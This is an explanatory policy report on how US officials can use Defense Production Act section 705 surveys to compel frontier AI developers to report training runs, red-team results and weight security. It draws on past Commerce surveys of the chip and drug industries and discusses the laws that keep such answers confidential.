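# Compulsory government surveys of frontier AI developers: what they can tell overseers, and what they cost

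## What governments want to know about AI development and how they can compel answers

The United States government's broadest power to make companies answer questions about their business comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct and support industry for the national defense and collect information for that purpose. Officials have long used the act to send compulsory questionnaires to manufacturers. Since 2023 they have also tried to apply it to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time.

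Governments are drawn to compulsory surveys because they know less about AI development than the companies doing it. A developer knows months ahead how large its next training run will be and where it will take place. It also knows how its models performed in internal tests and how well it guards them against theft. Officials often learn that a model exists when the company announces it. Some developers publish safety reports alongside a release, and some share more with the government under voluntary arrangements, but in both cases the company largely decides what to disclose and when.

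An overseer, meaning any agency responsible for the public risks of AI, would want at least the following facts. Each is relevant to a decision the agency or its government may have to make.

| Fact | What the developer would report | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | Size, start date and expected end of the next large run | When to have testers ready, and how long other agencies have to prepare |
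| Computing clusters | Location, owner and number of chips | Which companies to question, and how to set export controls on chips |
| Red-team results | What happened when testers deliberately tried to make the model show dangerous abilities or fail its safeguards | Whether to warn hospitals, utilities or banks, or press for stronger safeguards |
| Protection of model weights | Who can reach the files of numbers that make up the trained model, and what stops a thief from copying them | Whether to offer counterintelligence help or set a security standard |
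| Internal use | What the company does with models it has not released, including automated AI research (AI systems doing the work of building and improving AI systems) | Whether checks at the point of release come too late |

Governments gain more from compelling answers on some of these topics than on others. Outsiders can already learn a good deal about computing clusters from building permits, power contracts and satellite images, whereas a developer's internal use of its models leaves almost no trace outside the company. Some answers also go out of date faster than others. A description of a large data center stays roughly right for a while because the center takes many months to build, but a red-team result may describe a model that the developer retrained the following week.

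### Training computation as a threshold

A government that wants answers from frontier developers has to define in law which companies it means. Lawmakers have often used training computation, because capability, the natural criterion, can't be measured until the model exists, and experts disagree about the tests. Training computation is the total number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. This total is easy to confuse with computer speed, which is the number of operations performed per second.

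Suppose a developer has 30,000 chips, each with a rated speed of 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of the rated speed, or 4 × 10^14. Together they carry out 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 1.04 × 10^24 per day. At that rate, the run reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days. With 100,000 of the same chips, it would take about 29 days.

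The developer sets every input to that sum before the run begins, so a threshold of this kind can trigger a report in advance, and a company can tell whether it has to file without judging how dangerous its model will be. But the threshold stays fixed while developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation. A small model trained on the outputs of a large one can gain much of the larger model's skill with a fraction of the computation, and a training total leaves out the computation a model performs later, while it works on a user's problem. A figure like 10^26 is therefore a tolerable way to decide who has to answer questions, but a poor measure of risk.

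### Four instruments

In public debate, words like "reporting" and "transparency" are often used for several quite different demands. These demands differ in what a government learns from them and in how much they cost.

An industrial base survey is a compulsory questionnaire sent to companies in one industry, normally once, for one study. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these surveys and also administers export controls, says they happen "on occasion" and usually cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances, production, research spending, investment and export controls. In a current example from outside AI, Newsroom America reported that BIS and the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities in November 2026 to find out what holds back industrial 3D printing in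 the defense supply chain. Because every recipient gets the same questions at about the same time, the agency can compare companies with one another, but the answers then start to go out of date.

A standing report is one that a company must file on a fixed schedule, without a new request each time. It lets an agency see changes from one period to the next and learn of facts that a single survey would miss because they arose later. The company must prepare the report every period, even when nothing of interest has happened.

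A company files an incident report after a specified harmful or dangerous event, such as the theft of model weights. This requires little work from a company when few such events occur. But the report can't inform the government until after the event, and it depends on the company noticing the event and agreeing that it meets the definition.

In a pre-release review, government staff examine a model before the company offers it to the public. They can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's results. Of the four instruments, this one is the most likely to delay a release, because the company may have to wait for the examiners to finish. The other three require no wait unless a law imposes one.

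### What section 705 allows

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Three of its original seven parts, or titles, remain active, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst's testimony to a House subcommittee. Title I lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII holds the general provisions, including section 705, which lets the President compel information.

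Section 705 applies to "any person", not only to defense contractors or companies that take federal money. The President may use it, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information, require a person to write reports and keep records, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Because these powers include requiring reports and record-keeping, the statute does not limit the government to a single questionnaire, whatever BIS's usual practice.

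The DPA limits the purpose of a demand, which must be necessary or appropriate, in the President's discretion, to enforcing or administering the act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this includes industry studies, which assess whether American industry can support the national defense. The act defines "national defense" broadly. The definition that Levin quotes includes military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling and the protection of critical infrastructure. A study of whether the country has enough advanced chips for its military clearly qualifies, but there is legal dispute over whether questions about the dangers of a commercial AI model do.

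The President must issue regulations ensuring that two conditions are met before the government sends any questions. A competent authority must have defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and adequate and authoritative data must not already be available from a federal or other responsible agency. The second condition seems easy to meet for data on red-team results or internal use of AI, which no agency routinely collects across the industry. It could rule out questions about data centers if energy regulators already hold the answers.

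If a company ignores a subpoena, a federal district court can order it to comply and punish a refusal as contempt. Under the neighboring section 706, the President can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who violates the act. Willful failure to comply is also a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both. Congress last raised the maximum fine in 1992, from $1,000. A fine of that size is no deterrent to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. Prison for an individual, or a contempt penalty, which section 705 does not cap, is presumably a stronger deterrent. Those who answer get some protection. A company can supply certified copies and keep its original records on site, a person under subpoena may bring a lawyer, and officials may not publish confidential answers unless they find that secrecy would harm the national defense.

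Section 705 of the DPA lets the government collect information, but not stop a training run or delay a release. Any action the government takes in response to that information needs a separate legal basis. Other laws can also compel answers. For instance, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President demand records of transactions with a foreign interest after declaring an emergency.

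The power is also temporary. Most of the DPA expires on a set date unless Congress renews it, and section 705 is not among the few exceptions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes late. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) identifies two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. After the second lapse, the expiration date moved to September 30, 2026. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August for a stopgap funding law, would extend it to December 11. The stopgap law the President signed on September 2 funds the government until the same day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production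 Starts*. Section 705 provides that its authority continues for two years after the act ends, but since the expiration date also applies to section 705, it is unclear how much weight a court would give that provision.

Congress is considering a longer renewal. In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for H.R. 7688, which would extend the act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer to $100,000. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would bar the President from using the information power to collect sensitive personal data. It would also set up a subcommittee of officials to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect activities essential to national defense. No companion bill had appeared in the Senate by mid-August.

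### From the President to the questionnaire

Presidents delegate these surveys. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) gives most DPA powers to department heads, and gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to carry out industrial base assessments. It also delegates the subpoena power, on the statute's condition that officials first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry. The law firm Covington's note *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026) calls the order the government's "operating manual" for the DPA. President Trump clarified parts of the order in March 2026.

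Within Commerce, BIS conducts these surveys. It set out its procedure in a July 2015 rule, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*, which created part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (15 CFR part 702).

Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first set the survey's scope and purpose. The rule also leaves it to them to check that the questions do not duplicate data they could get elsewhere. Separately, the Paperwork Reduction Act requires the White House budget office to approve federal questionnaires. BIS holds a generic clearance, which covers a whole class of surveys, and BIS says this shortens the time to results. BIS then sends each company a letter with the objectives, confidentiality terms and a deadline. The survey typically covers facilities, products, suppliers and customers, employment, finances, and research and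 development. A company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge.

Under Part 702, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces on its website, a company that gives only totals where the survey requires specifics has not complied. A private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a company from answering, because the duty under the DPA overrides it. That would matter for AI developers, whose contracts with cloud providers and chip suppliers may well contain such agreements. A company can ask for more time, generally no more than two weeks at once, but the original deadline still applies while BIS considers the request. If the company still fails to answer, BIS may issue a subpoena and go to court.

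Some of the grounds for exemption would leave gaps in a survey of frontier AI. BIS may excuse a company with no physical presence in the United States, which describes many foreign developers. It may also excuse a company that has been in business for less than a year. That makes sense for a small machine shop, but a new AI laboratory can raise enough money to train a large model within months of its founding. BIS could refuse either exemption.

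The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) standard notice to survey recipients, also on its website, describes any forecasts in a response as speculative and for aggregate, statistical use. That is reasonable for a manufacturer's guess at next year's sales. But an AI overseer may most want to know the size and date of one company's next training run, which is also a forecast and loses most of its value in aggregate.

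### Two tests for any compulsory request

A government's legal power to demand answers is little evidence that using it is worthwhile. Any case in which a government has demanded answers, from shipbuilders to AI developers, can be judged by whether the answers informed a decision and whether answering delayed any work.

To pass on the first count, a request should lead to an identifiable decision that officials would have made differently, or later, without the answers, such as a change to an export rule or a warning to power companies. A published study is not enough by itself, since an agency can produce one that nobody acts on. Supporters of surveys can fairly object that this test is too narrow, because an accurate picture of an industry is useful in an unforeseen emergency, and agencies may act on confidential answers without disclosing that they did. A lack of visible decisions is therefore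 weaker evidence of failure than it looks, though a power that has been in use for decades should have produced some public evidence of its effects.

Every questionnaire takes staff time, and agencies publish estimates of the hours, but it delays development only if a training run, a release or a line of research starts or finishes later than it otherwise would have. A law that makes a company wait for permission causes this kind of delay directly. Without a waiting period, a request can slow development only by occupying people the work needs. In a large company, those people are unlikely to include the lawyers and accountants who fill in most of a survey, but they may include the much smaller number of researchers who know what the next training run will involve.

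## How compulsory surveys have worked in other industries

In the press release *BIS Deploys Assessment On The Use Of Mature-node Chip* (2024), BIS counted more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects from shipbuilding to rocket propulsion. One of the best documented is a survey of the chip industry, which BIS sent out in October 2022 on Congress's orders.

### One survey from start to finish

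A survey normally begins with a request from another agency, such as the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA. Many agencies have neither the analysts nor the legal power to make companies answer, as BIS explained to the White House budget office in its 2025 *Supporting Statement* for the whole survey program. The request for the chip survey came from Congress. Section 9904 of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2021 required the Commerce Department to use section 705 to assess whether the American chip industry could support the national defense. It also listed 12 topics, including costs, supply chains, subsidies and dealings with the Chinese government, according to the final report, BIS's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023).

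BIS then drafted the questions over several months. It consulted officials from six departments and agencies, two trade associations, and companies including Intel, Micron, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. It also ran what it calls a field test, in which academics, officials and company representatives try out a draft and comment on it. This helps BIS avoid asking for figures that companies don't keep.

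The drawback is that companies help shape questions they must later answer. The chip survey asked companies for their views on burdensome regulations and on how the government could support the industry. The final report then recommended a permanent tax credit for chip factories, more visas for skilled workers, and an extra research credit in areas affected by export controls. These may be good policies, but the industry could have asked for them without a survey.

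An ordinary request for the White House budget office's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act involves two rounds of public comment, of 60 and 30 days. BIS does this every three years to renew its generic clearance, and in between it files only a short package for each survey. It prepared the *Supporting Statement* for the chip survey in early October 2022 and sent out the questions on October 21. The shorter process was quick, but it gave the public no formal opportunity to comment on the questions themselves. As a safeguard for recipients, the government can't penalize anyone for ignoring a questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the budget office.

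The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. A survey of 200 chip companies is plainly covered, but there may be fewer than ten frontier AI developers, so an agency could try to avoid clearance by questioning nine or fewer. The budget office's regulations presume that questions sent to all or most of an industry reach at least ten companies, so an agency that questioned every frontier developer would have to show that there were fewer than ten. BIS would gain little from this exemption because it already has a generic clearance, but an agency without one could save months.

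BIS planned to survey about 1,000 organizations but wrote to about 200 that design, make or distribute chips in the United States. It left the makers of chipmaking equipment and materials for a later survey, which may explain the difference. Its web page for the project, *U.S. Microelectronics Industrial Base Assessment*, still has only the initial report.

Companies had 30 days to respond, but BIS did not finish collecting data until May 2023, seven months after it sent the survey. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* for respondents, a response is complete only when BIS certifies it, and companies normally get their first attempt back with required changes and a new deadline. Chasing and correcting answers was probably the largest expense, since $796,800 of the roughly $1.26 million a year that BIS budgeted for the survey was for "compliance support".

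BIS estimated a much lower cost to companies of $664,000 in total, based on 16 hours of work at each of 1,000 organizations. It valued that time at the industry's average wage of $41.50 an hour and added nothing for outside lawyers. At 16 hours each, the 194 organizations that responded would have spent about 3,100 hours, or roughly a year and a half of one person's work.

Those 194 responses came from about 97 percent of the organizations BIS wrote to. For the program as a whole, BIS assumes a response rate of only 75 percent, even though answering is compulsory. BIS estimates that the respondents to the chip survey accounted for 95 percent of the revenue of chip sellers headquartered in the United States and 63 percent of chip sales worldwide.

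BIS combined the answers with public data on 500 of the world's largest chip companies and published its report in December 2023, 14 months after sending the survey. It estimated that the United States carried out 12 percent of the world's chip fabrication and less than 2 percent of assembly, testing and packaging. Respondents named 78 chemicals whose supply from domestic sources worried them.

The government made its largest decision about the industry two months before the survey went out, when President Biden signed a law in August 2022 providing $52 billion for domestic chip production. The report's clearest result was another survey. The Secretary of Commerce read in the report that Chinese overcapacity could make older kinds of chips unprofitable to produce elsewhere, and asked BIS to find out how much American companies relied on Chinese suppliers for them.

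### Chips, drug ingredients and 3D printing

BIS has since started at least three more surveys of manufacturers, which the table compares with the first chip survey. The number of drug companies comes from the American Hospital Association (2024), and the 3D-printing figure from the department's announcement as published in Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). The other figures are from BIS.

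| Survey | Sent out | Companies asked | Responses | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics | October 2022 | About 200 | 194 | December 2023, after 14 months |
| Mature-node chips | January 2024 | Not stated | 97 chip users and 22 suppliers | December 2024, after almost 11 months |
| Active pharmaceutical ingredients | Planned for winter 2024 | More than 200 | Not stated | Promised by summer 2026 |
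| Additive manufacturing (3D printing) | November 2026 | About 500 | Collection under way | None yet |

Mature-node chips are older designs that manufacturers still use in large numbers in cars, medical devices and weapons. BIS surveyed manufacturers to find out how many of these chips came from Chinese-owned factories and how widely they were used, which no single manufacturer could have estimated from its own records. The *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* estimated that Chinese-owned factories made only 2.8 percent of the chips in respondents' products, but that about two-thirds of the products, measured by revenue, contained or probably contained at least one.

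In the same survey, about 44 percent of the chip users couldn't determine whether their products contained any chips from Chinese-owned factories. To limit the work, BIS had told respondents not to ask their suppliers, so it learned only what the companies already knew. A frontier developer would have less trouble answering most of the questions an overseer might ask, because they concern its own training runs, tests and security. But like many of the chip users, it might not know where the parts in its data centers came from.

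BIS said the mature-node results were mainly for shaping policy on Chinese chips in general and preparing for a law that, from December 2027, bars federal agencies from buying products with chips from certain Chinese companies. Among defense-related products known or expected to contain chips from Chinese-owned factories, respondents could name the factory for just 23 percent. This gave officials writing the purchasing rules reason to expect that many suppliers would struggle to comply.

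The survey is harder to link to any trade measure. President Biden announced in the spring of 2024, months before the report, that the tariff on Chinese chips would rise from 25 to 50 percent. The US Trade Representative opened an investigation into China's chip industry in late December 2024, within weeks of the report's release (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). The survey may have contributed to that decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

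The survey of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that give medicines their effect, has taken longer. The Department of Health and Human Services requested it to help plan and fund domestic production. BIS announced it in July 2024 in *BIS To Conduct Assessment Of U.S. Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Industrial Base* and promised a public report by summer 2026, about two years later. In June 2026, its *U.S. Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Survey* page still described the assessment as under way.

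The health department spent money before it had the survey's results. Levin told Congress that in October 2024 it awarded about $17.5 million under Title III of the DPA to a company making drug ingredients and their starting materials. The survey could still influence later awards.

The additive-manufacturing survey is more likely to change a decision, because the department that wants the answers also controls the rules for approving parts. Before the military accepts a 3D-printed part, it has to approve the raw material, the machine, the software and the finished shape, which can take years of testing. The Department of War intends to use the answers to write common standards for the armed services and to decide where to invest in new capacity.

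BIS began notifying companies on November 16, 2026. If these companies have the same 30 days as the chip companies, the first answers are due on December 16, five days after the DPA would lapse under the extension that senators drafted in August. BIS says it usually delivers a final report 12 to 18 months after a formal request. Counting from the first notices, the report would arrive between November 2027 and May 2028.

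### Complaints and audits

Companies have left few complaints about these surveys on the public record. When BIS sought to renew its generic clearance in 2025, it asked for permission to survey up to 28,000 companies a year, which would take them 308,000 hours in total. It received one public comment in the first 60 days and described it as "non-responsive". The surveys may not be much of a burden, but companies can also raise objections privately while BIS is drafting the questions, and some may be reluctant to criticize the agency that decides on their export licenses.

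Figures from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggest that it understates how long its surveys take. It told the budget office that a survey takes 11 hours on average, ranging from 8 to 14. But it had estimated 16 hours for the chip survey, and it put the drug-ingredient questionnaire at 20. These two are a large part of its recent work, since BIS listed only five surveys under the clearance since the previous renewal, including one of frontier AI developers.

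The drug-ingredient questionnaire is an Excel workbook with 15 numbered parts. BIS warned companies not to copy and paste their answers, because this could corrupt the file and force them to start again. They had to return the workbook by email, and could protect it with a password sent in a separate message. A drug company might accept that level of security for figures on factory capacity, but an AI developer describing how it protects its model weights would have good reason to want stronger protection.

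In *Defense Production Act* (2025), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed how agencies use the act. It noted that four departments had requested or completed industrial base assessments to understand supply chains, such as those for microelectronics. Its main criticism, however, was that agencies had not collected or shared lessons from making Title III investments or monitoring their results.

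Outsiders would struggle to audit the surveys because BIS does not always publish what it learns. On its list of completed assessments, it marks a 2019 study of integrated circuits as having no publicly available data, so nobody outside the government can check whether the study was valuable to the officials who read it.

### Where a one-time survey falls short for AI

These surveys have been most useful for mapping how companies depend on one another and on foreign suppliers. Nearly all large chip companies publish their accounts, so BIS could have estimated the industry's revenue without compelling anyone to respond. But the accounts would not have shown which chemicals were hard to obtain, or how many American products contained Chinese chips. Facts like these also change slowly, since a chip factory takes years to build, so 14-month-old data on the industry is still fairly accurate.

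In 14 months, a frontier AI developer could complete four 96-day training runs in a row, with time to spare. BIS questionnaires also mostly cover the past, usually three years of historical data and estimates for one year ahead. BIS rarely surveys an industry again soon. It surveyed chip designers and manufacturers in 2017 and did not survey them again on that scale until 2022.

A survey of AI developers could be much faster, because much of the delay in surveys of other industries comes from collecting and correcting hundreds of responses and preparing a report for publication. With eight or nine respondents, officials could read every answer in the week it arrived. Most of the delay would then come from a 30-day deadline and any time spent correcting incomplete answers. That would be soon enough for facts about data centers and security practices, but BIS would have to repeat the survey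 to keep up with training runs and red-team results.

Having so few companies would also make the results harder to publish. BIS protects respondents by releasing only combined figures. Even among the 97 chip users, three large companies accounted for 80 percent of the estimated use of chips from Chinese-owned factories. With eight or nine AI developers, one company could work out a good deal about its closest rival from a published total. BIS would probably have to leave the most informative figures out of any public report, so Congress and outside researchers would learn much less than the officials allowed to read the individual answers.

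## The 2021 chip shortage request and the protection of trade secrets

A year before BIS sent out its compulsory chip survey, the Commerce Department asked the chip industry for similar data on a voluntary basis. A global chip shortage had idled American car plants, and officials had met with companies for months without learning where the chips were going. *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo blamed a lack of trust. Chipmakers suspected some customers of buying two or three times what they needed, and customers complained that chipmakers wouldn't tell them clearly how much they would get.

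The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021) on September 24, with answers due on November 8. Half of its 26 questions were for companies that make or supply chips, and half were for companies that use them. The notice asked suppliers for their inventories in days, their largest order backlogs, and the top three customers for each backlogged product, with each customer's share of sales. It asked users to estimate how many chips they would buy in the next six months if supply were unlimited, and how many they expected to get. With full answers from both sides, officials could have identified hoarders by comparing what a chipmaker delivered to a customer with what that customer said it needed.

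Raimondo said she did not want to force anyone to answer but might use the DPA if companies failed to comply. The department said its decision would depend on the number and quality of the replies (Lee and Yang, 2021, *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data*).

Companies also had reason to doubt that their answers would stay secret. In the notice, BIS promised not to publish anything a company properly marked as confidential, and told companies to submit a separate public version. But its *Supporting Statement for Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, which it sent to the White House budget office, gave "no assurances of confidentiality" and said the public could see everything companies submitted, even if they asked for it to be kept secret. The same document also promised to protect confidential business information.

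### What the companies left out

The strongest objections came from Taiwan and South Korea. The general counsel of TSMC, which has more than half of the world market for made-to-order chips, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economy ministry said the island's chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. An individual investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from giving customers' names to foreign governments.

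Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips, also worried about their bargaining power with customers. Many devices use the same memory chip design, so a customer who learned both companies' inventories and prices could more easily push one to undercut the other. An analyst also told Lee and Yang that giving the United States information about Chinese customers carried geopolitical risks.

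Many chipmakers had signed non-disclosure agreements with their customers. An analyst told Northam (2021), in *Computer chip makers can't share all the data the U.S. wants*, that the department had agreed to let companies make customer data less specific, for instance by giving a customer's industry instead of its name. Bloomberg and Kim, in *US May Increase Pressure for Additional Semiconductor Data*, and Lee and Yang described several of the submissions.

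| Company | What it left out | How it filed |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Customer data and inventory levels | Marked everything confidential |
| SK Hynix | Inventory by product | Gave inventory by industry, such as computers, and marked some data confidential |
| TSMC | Customer-specific information | Filed confidentially |
| ASE (Taiwan) | Most columns of the public form | Attached a data sheet that the public could not open |
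| Tower Semiconductor (Israel) | Customer names | Gave customers' industries |

The carmakers Hyundai and Kia reportedly decided not to reply. The department still received more than 150 replies, compared with the 100 that BIS had forecast, and nearly every major chipmaker replied.

The Commerce Department reported in January 2022, in *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, that median demand for the chips buyers highlighted was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019. The median inventory of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days to less than five. The main bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity, and the shortages were worst in a few types of older chip.

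The inventory figure drew the most attention, but Knight pointed out in *US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* that it came from only 25 chip users and was at least four months old. It described the worst of the shortage rather than the whole market.

These answers had a modest effect on policy. The department said it would work with industry on the scarcest types of chip and look into unusually high prices. It also used the findings to argue for $52 billion in subsidies, which the Senate had already approved. It did not report whether anyone had been hoarding chips, one of the main things Raimondo had wanted to know. Officials would have struggled to find out, because companies withheld the customer names needed to match suppliers' answers with buyers'.

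The threat of compulsion may have persuaded more companies to reply, but officials still did not get the most sensitive details. Under BIS's rules for compulsory surveys, a company cannot cite a non-disclosure agreement or substitute totals for specifics, so several of these replies would have been inadequate in such a survey. A compulsory survey would also have given companies stronger legal protection, because the secrecy rule in section 705 covers only information the government obtains under that section.

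### The laws that keep answers secret

The secrecy rule in section 705, as printed in the U.S. Code, applies to any information that the President considers confidential or that a company asks the government to keep confidential. Anyone who willfully publishes or discloses such information can be imprisoned for up to a year, fined up to $10,000, or both. Companies that answer a survey from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) do not have to ask for this protection, because the bureau treats every answer as confidential.

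The one exception is for answers whose secrecy would harm the national defense. The President has delegated the power to decide which answers those are to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. Neither section 705 nor BIS's survey rule requires the Under Secretary to warn the company before disclosing its answers or to explain the decision.

The Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal law, applies to federal employees however the government obtained the information, so it would have protected the voluntary answers of 2021. An employee who reveals a company's trade secrets or confidential business data without legal authority can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose their job. But the Act allows disclosures that another law authorizes, so if the Under Secretary decided to release an answer under section 705, the answer would probably lose both protections.

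Journalists, rivals and members of the public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires agencies to release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, and the Trade Secrets Act generally requires it to do so.

The Supreme Court made Exemption 4 much easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores took in from food stamps. For decades, lower courts had required evidence that releasing such data would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance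 of privacy. It did not decide whether information loses protection without that assurance.

BIS gives an assurance of confidentiality in its compulsory surveys, so an AI developer that kept its test results private would have a strong claim under Exemption 4. The chip companies had a weaker claim in 2021, because a requester could have quoted BIS's statement that it had given no assurances. An AI developer might still have to show that a description of a model's dangers counts as commercial information. It would also lose protection for any result it later published, for example in a safety report at the model's release.

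Exemption 3 offers firmer protection for records that another law specifically keeps secret. That law must either leave officials no discretion to release the records, or set particular criteria for withholding them or name particular types of information to withhold. The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) includes the laws that protect census answers and the plans companies must file before large mergers.

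Section 705 may not meet this standard. A nearly identical clause in export-control law allowed officials to release information if secrecy was contrary to the "national interest". In *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps*, Judge Robinson (1978), writing for a federal appeals court, held that the clause did not qualify because it covered anything the agency collected and gave officials almost unlimited discretion. Section 705 covers a similarly wide range of information. The government could reply that "national defense" is a narrower standard than "national interest", and Robinson cited with approval an atomic-energy law whose test was based on defense and security. The ruling does not settle the question for section 705, but it gives a company good reason not to rely on Exemption 3.

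The export-control law in *Kreps* had also lapsed for almost nine months, and Robinson left open whether information submitted earlier had lost its exemption during the gap. The same question could arise for AI developers, since the DPA lapsed in late 2025 and could lapse again on December 11, 2026. The DPA still allows prosecution for offenses committed before a lapse, but it is less clear whether a leak during a lapse would be a crime under section 705. The Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 have no expiration date.

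Other laws that protect companies' information can expire too. Companies that share data about cyberattacks are protected from liability only until the same date, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Who could read one red-team result

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that, in 6 of 20 attempts, it writes a working attack on a control system used by water utilities. Suppose also that BIS has ordered developers under section 705 to report such results, so the developer files its result and BIS's survey staff read it. In 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required developers to report such results and describe how they protect their model weights (Bullock 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*).

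Nothing in section 705 prevents the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials who collect a developer's answers from passing them to the agency's export-control staff. In 2021, BIS promised chip companies that their answers would not affect their chances of government funding, but it made no such promise about export enforcement. If a developer mentioned in its filing that it had given controlled technology to a foreign contractor, BIS could open an investigation. Companies can't refuse to answer on the ground that they might incriminate themselves, although individual employees can. A developer that expects this will have its lawyers remove every unnecessary detail, which makes the filing less useful to officials trying to understand the model. But a complete ban on using the answers for enforcement could let a company escape punishment by reporting its own violation.

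BIS can probably also share the result with other agencies that need it, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees the security of water systems, or the National Security Agency. BIS describes section 705 as a ban on *public* disclosure, and the law's history supports that reading. A paragraph added in 1953, covering information from the former price-control agency, expressly barred disclosure to other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress deleted that paragraph in 1992, and the remaining text does not mention other agencies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the penalties for unlawful disclosure also apply at the agency that receives the information, but each additional reader still makes a leak more likely.

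The Commerce Department's inspector general and the GAO have their own legal rights to agency records, so they could read the result while checking how BIS ran the program.

A congressional committee could probably obtain the red-team result too, although BIS might resist. The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress, but section 705 does not address the question. In 1975 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the kind of export reports later at issue in *Kreps*. Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused, citing the export law's secrecy clause, and handed them over only after the subcommittee voted to hold him in contempt. Congress has since made clear in export-control law that the secrecy clause does not justify withholding information from it, but it has not done so for section 705, and a future Secretary could therefore repeat Morton's argument.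 If the committee obtained the result, the Constitution would protect a member from prosecution for reading it aloud in a hearing.

The water utilities are in a worse position than any of these officials, even though they have the most urgent need to know. Because the utilities and the company that makes the control system are outside the federal government, BIS could give them the details only if the developer agreed or the Under Secretary decided that secrecy would harm the national defense. BIS would need to meet the same condition to share the result with an allied government's AI testers. It could issue a general warning about the control system without naming the developer or the model, but a warning specific enough to help engineers fix the flaw might reveal part of the filing. The developer can avoid the problem by warning the manufacturer directly.

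### If someone steals the answers

Laws against disclosure punish officials who leak trade secrets, but they do little to stop hackers. A government collection of filings from every frontier developer would attract hackers because they could learn about all the developers in one break-in.

Hackers have broken into comparable government collections before. In 2016 they stole companies' unpublished earnings reports from the Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system, and traders made more than $4 million from them, according to the commission. In January 2024 hackers broke into an online system where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. The agency found no evidence that the hackers copied anything, but it warned plants that they might have seen the data. The chemical security program's legal authority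 had expired six months earlier, but the government still had the data on its computers.

BIS says it follows the federal information-security law, which requires every agency to run a security program. The two agencies that suffered these break-ins were subject to the same law. Email, which BIS has used to collect surveys, is a particular weakness. In 2023 hackers linked to China read messages in Raimondo's government account.

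The harm from a theft would depend on what the developer had to file. A foreign intelligence service would learn something about the model's abilities from a sentence reporting 6 successes in 20 attempts, but the full record of those attempts could contain usable attack code. A detailed description of how the company guards its model weights could help a thief steal the model. The companies' own computers hold far more than any questionnaire would collect, so government storage adds to an existing risk.

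### Safeguards and what each gives up

BIS already publishes survey results only in aggregate, and in 2021 the Commerce Department let companies aggregate some data before submitting it. Aggregating data before submission protects secrets from officials as well as the public, so it limits the damage from a hack. But it would defeat the purpose of many questions about AI. An official who learned only that some developer's model could attack a water system would not know whose safeguards to check.

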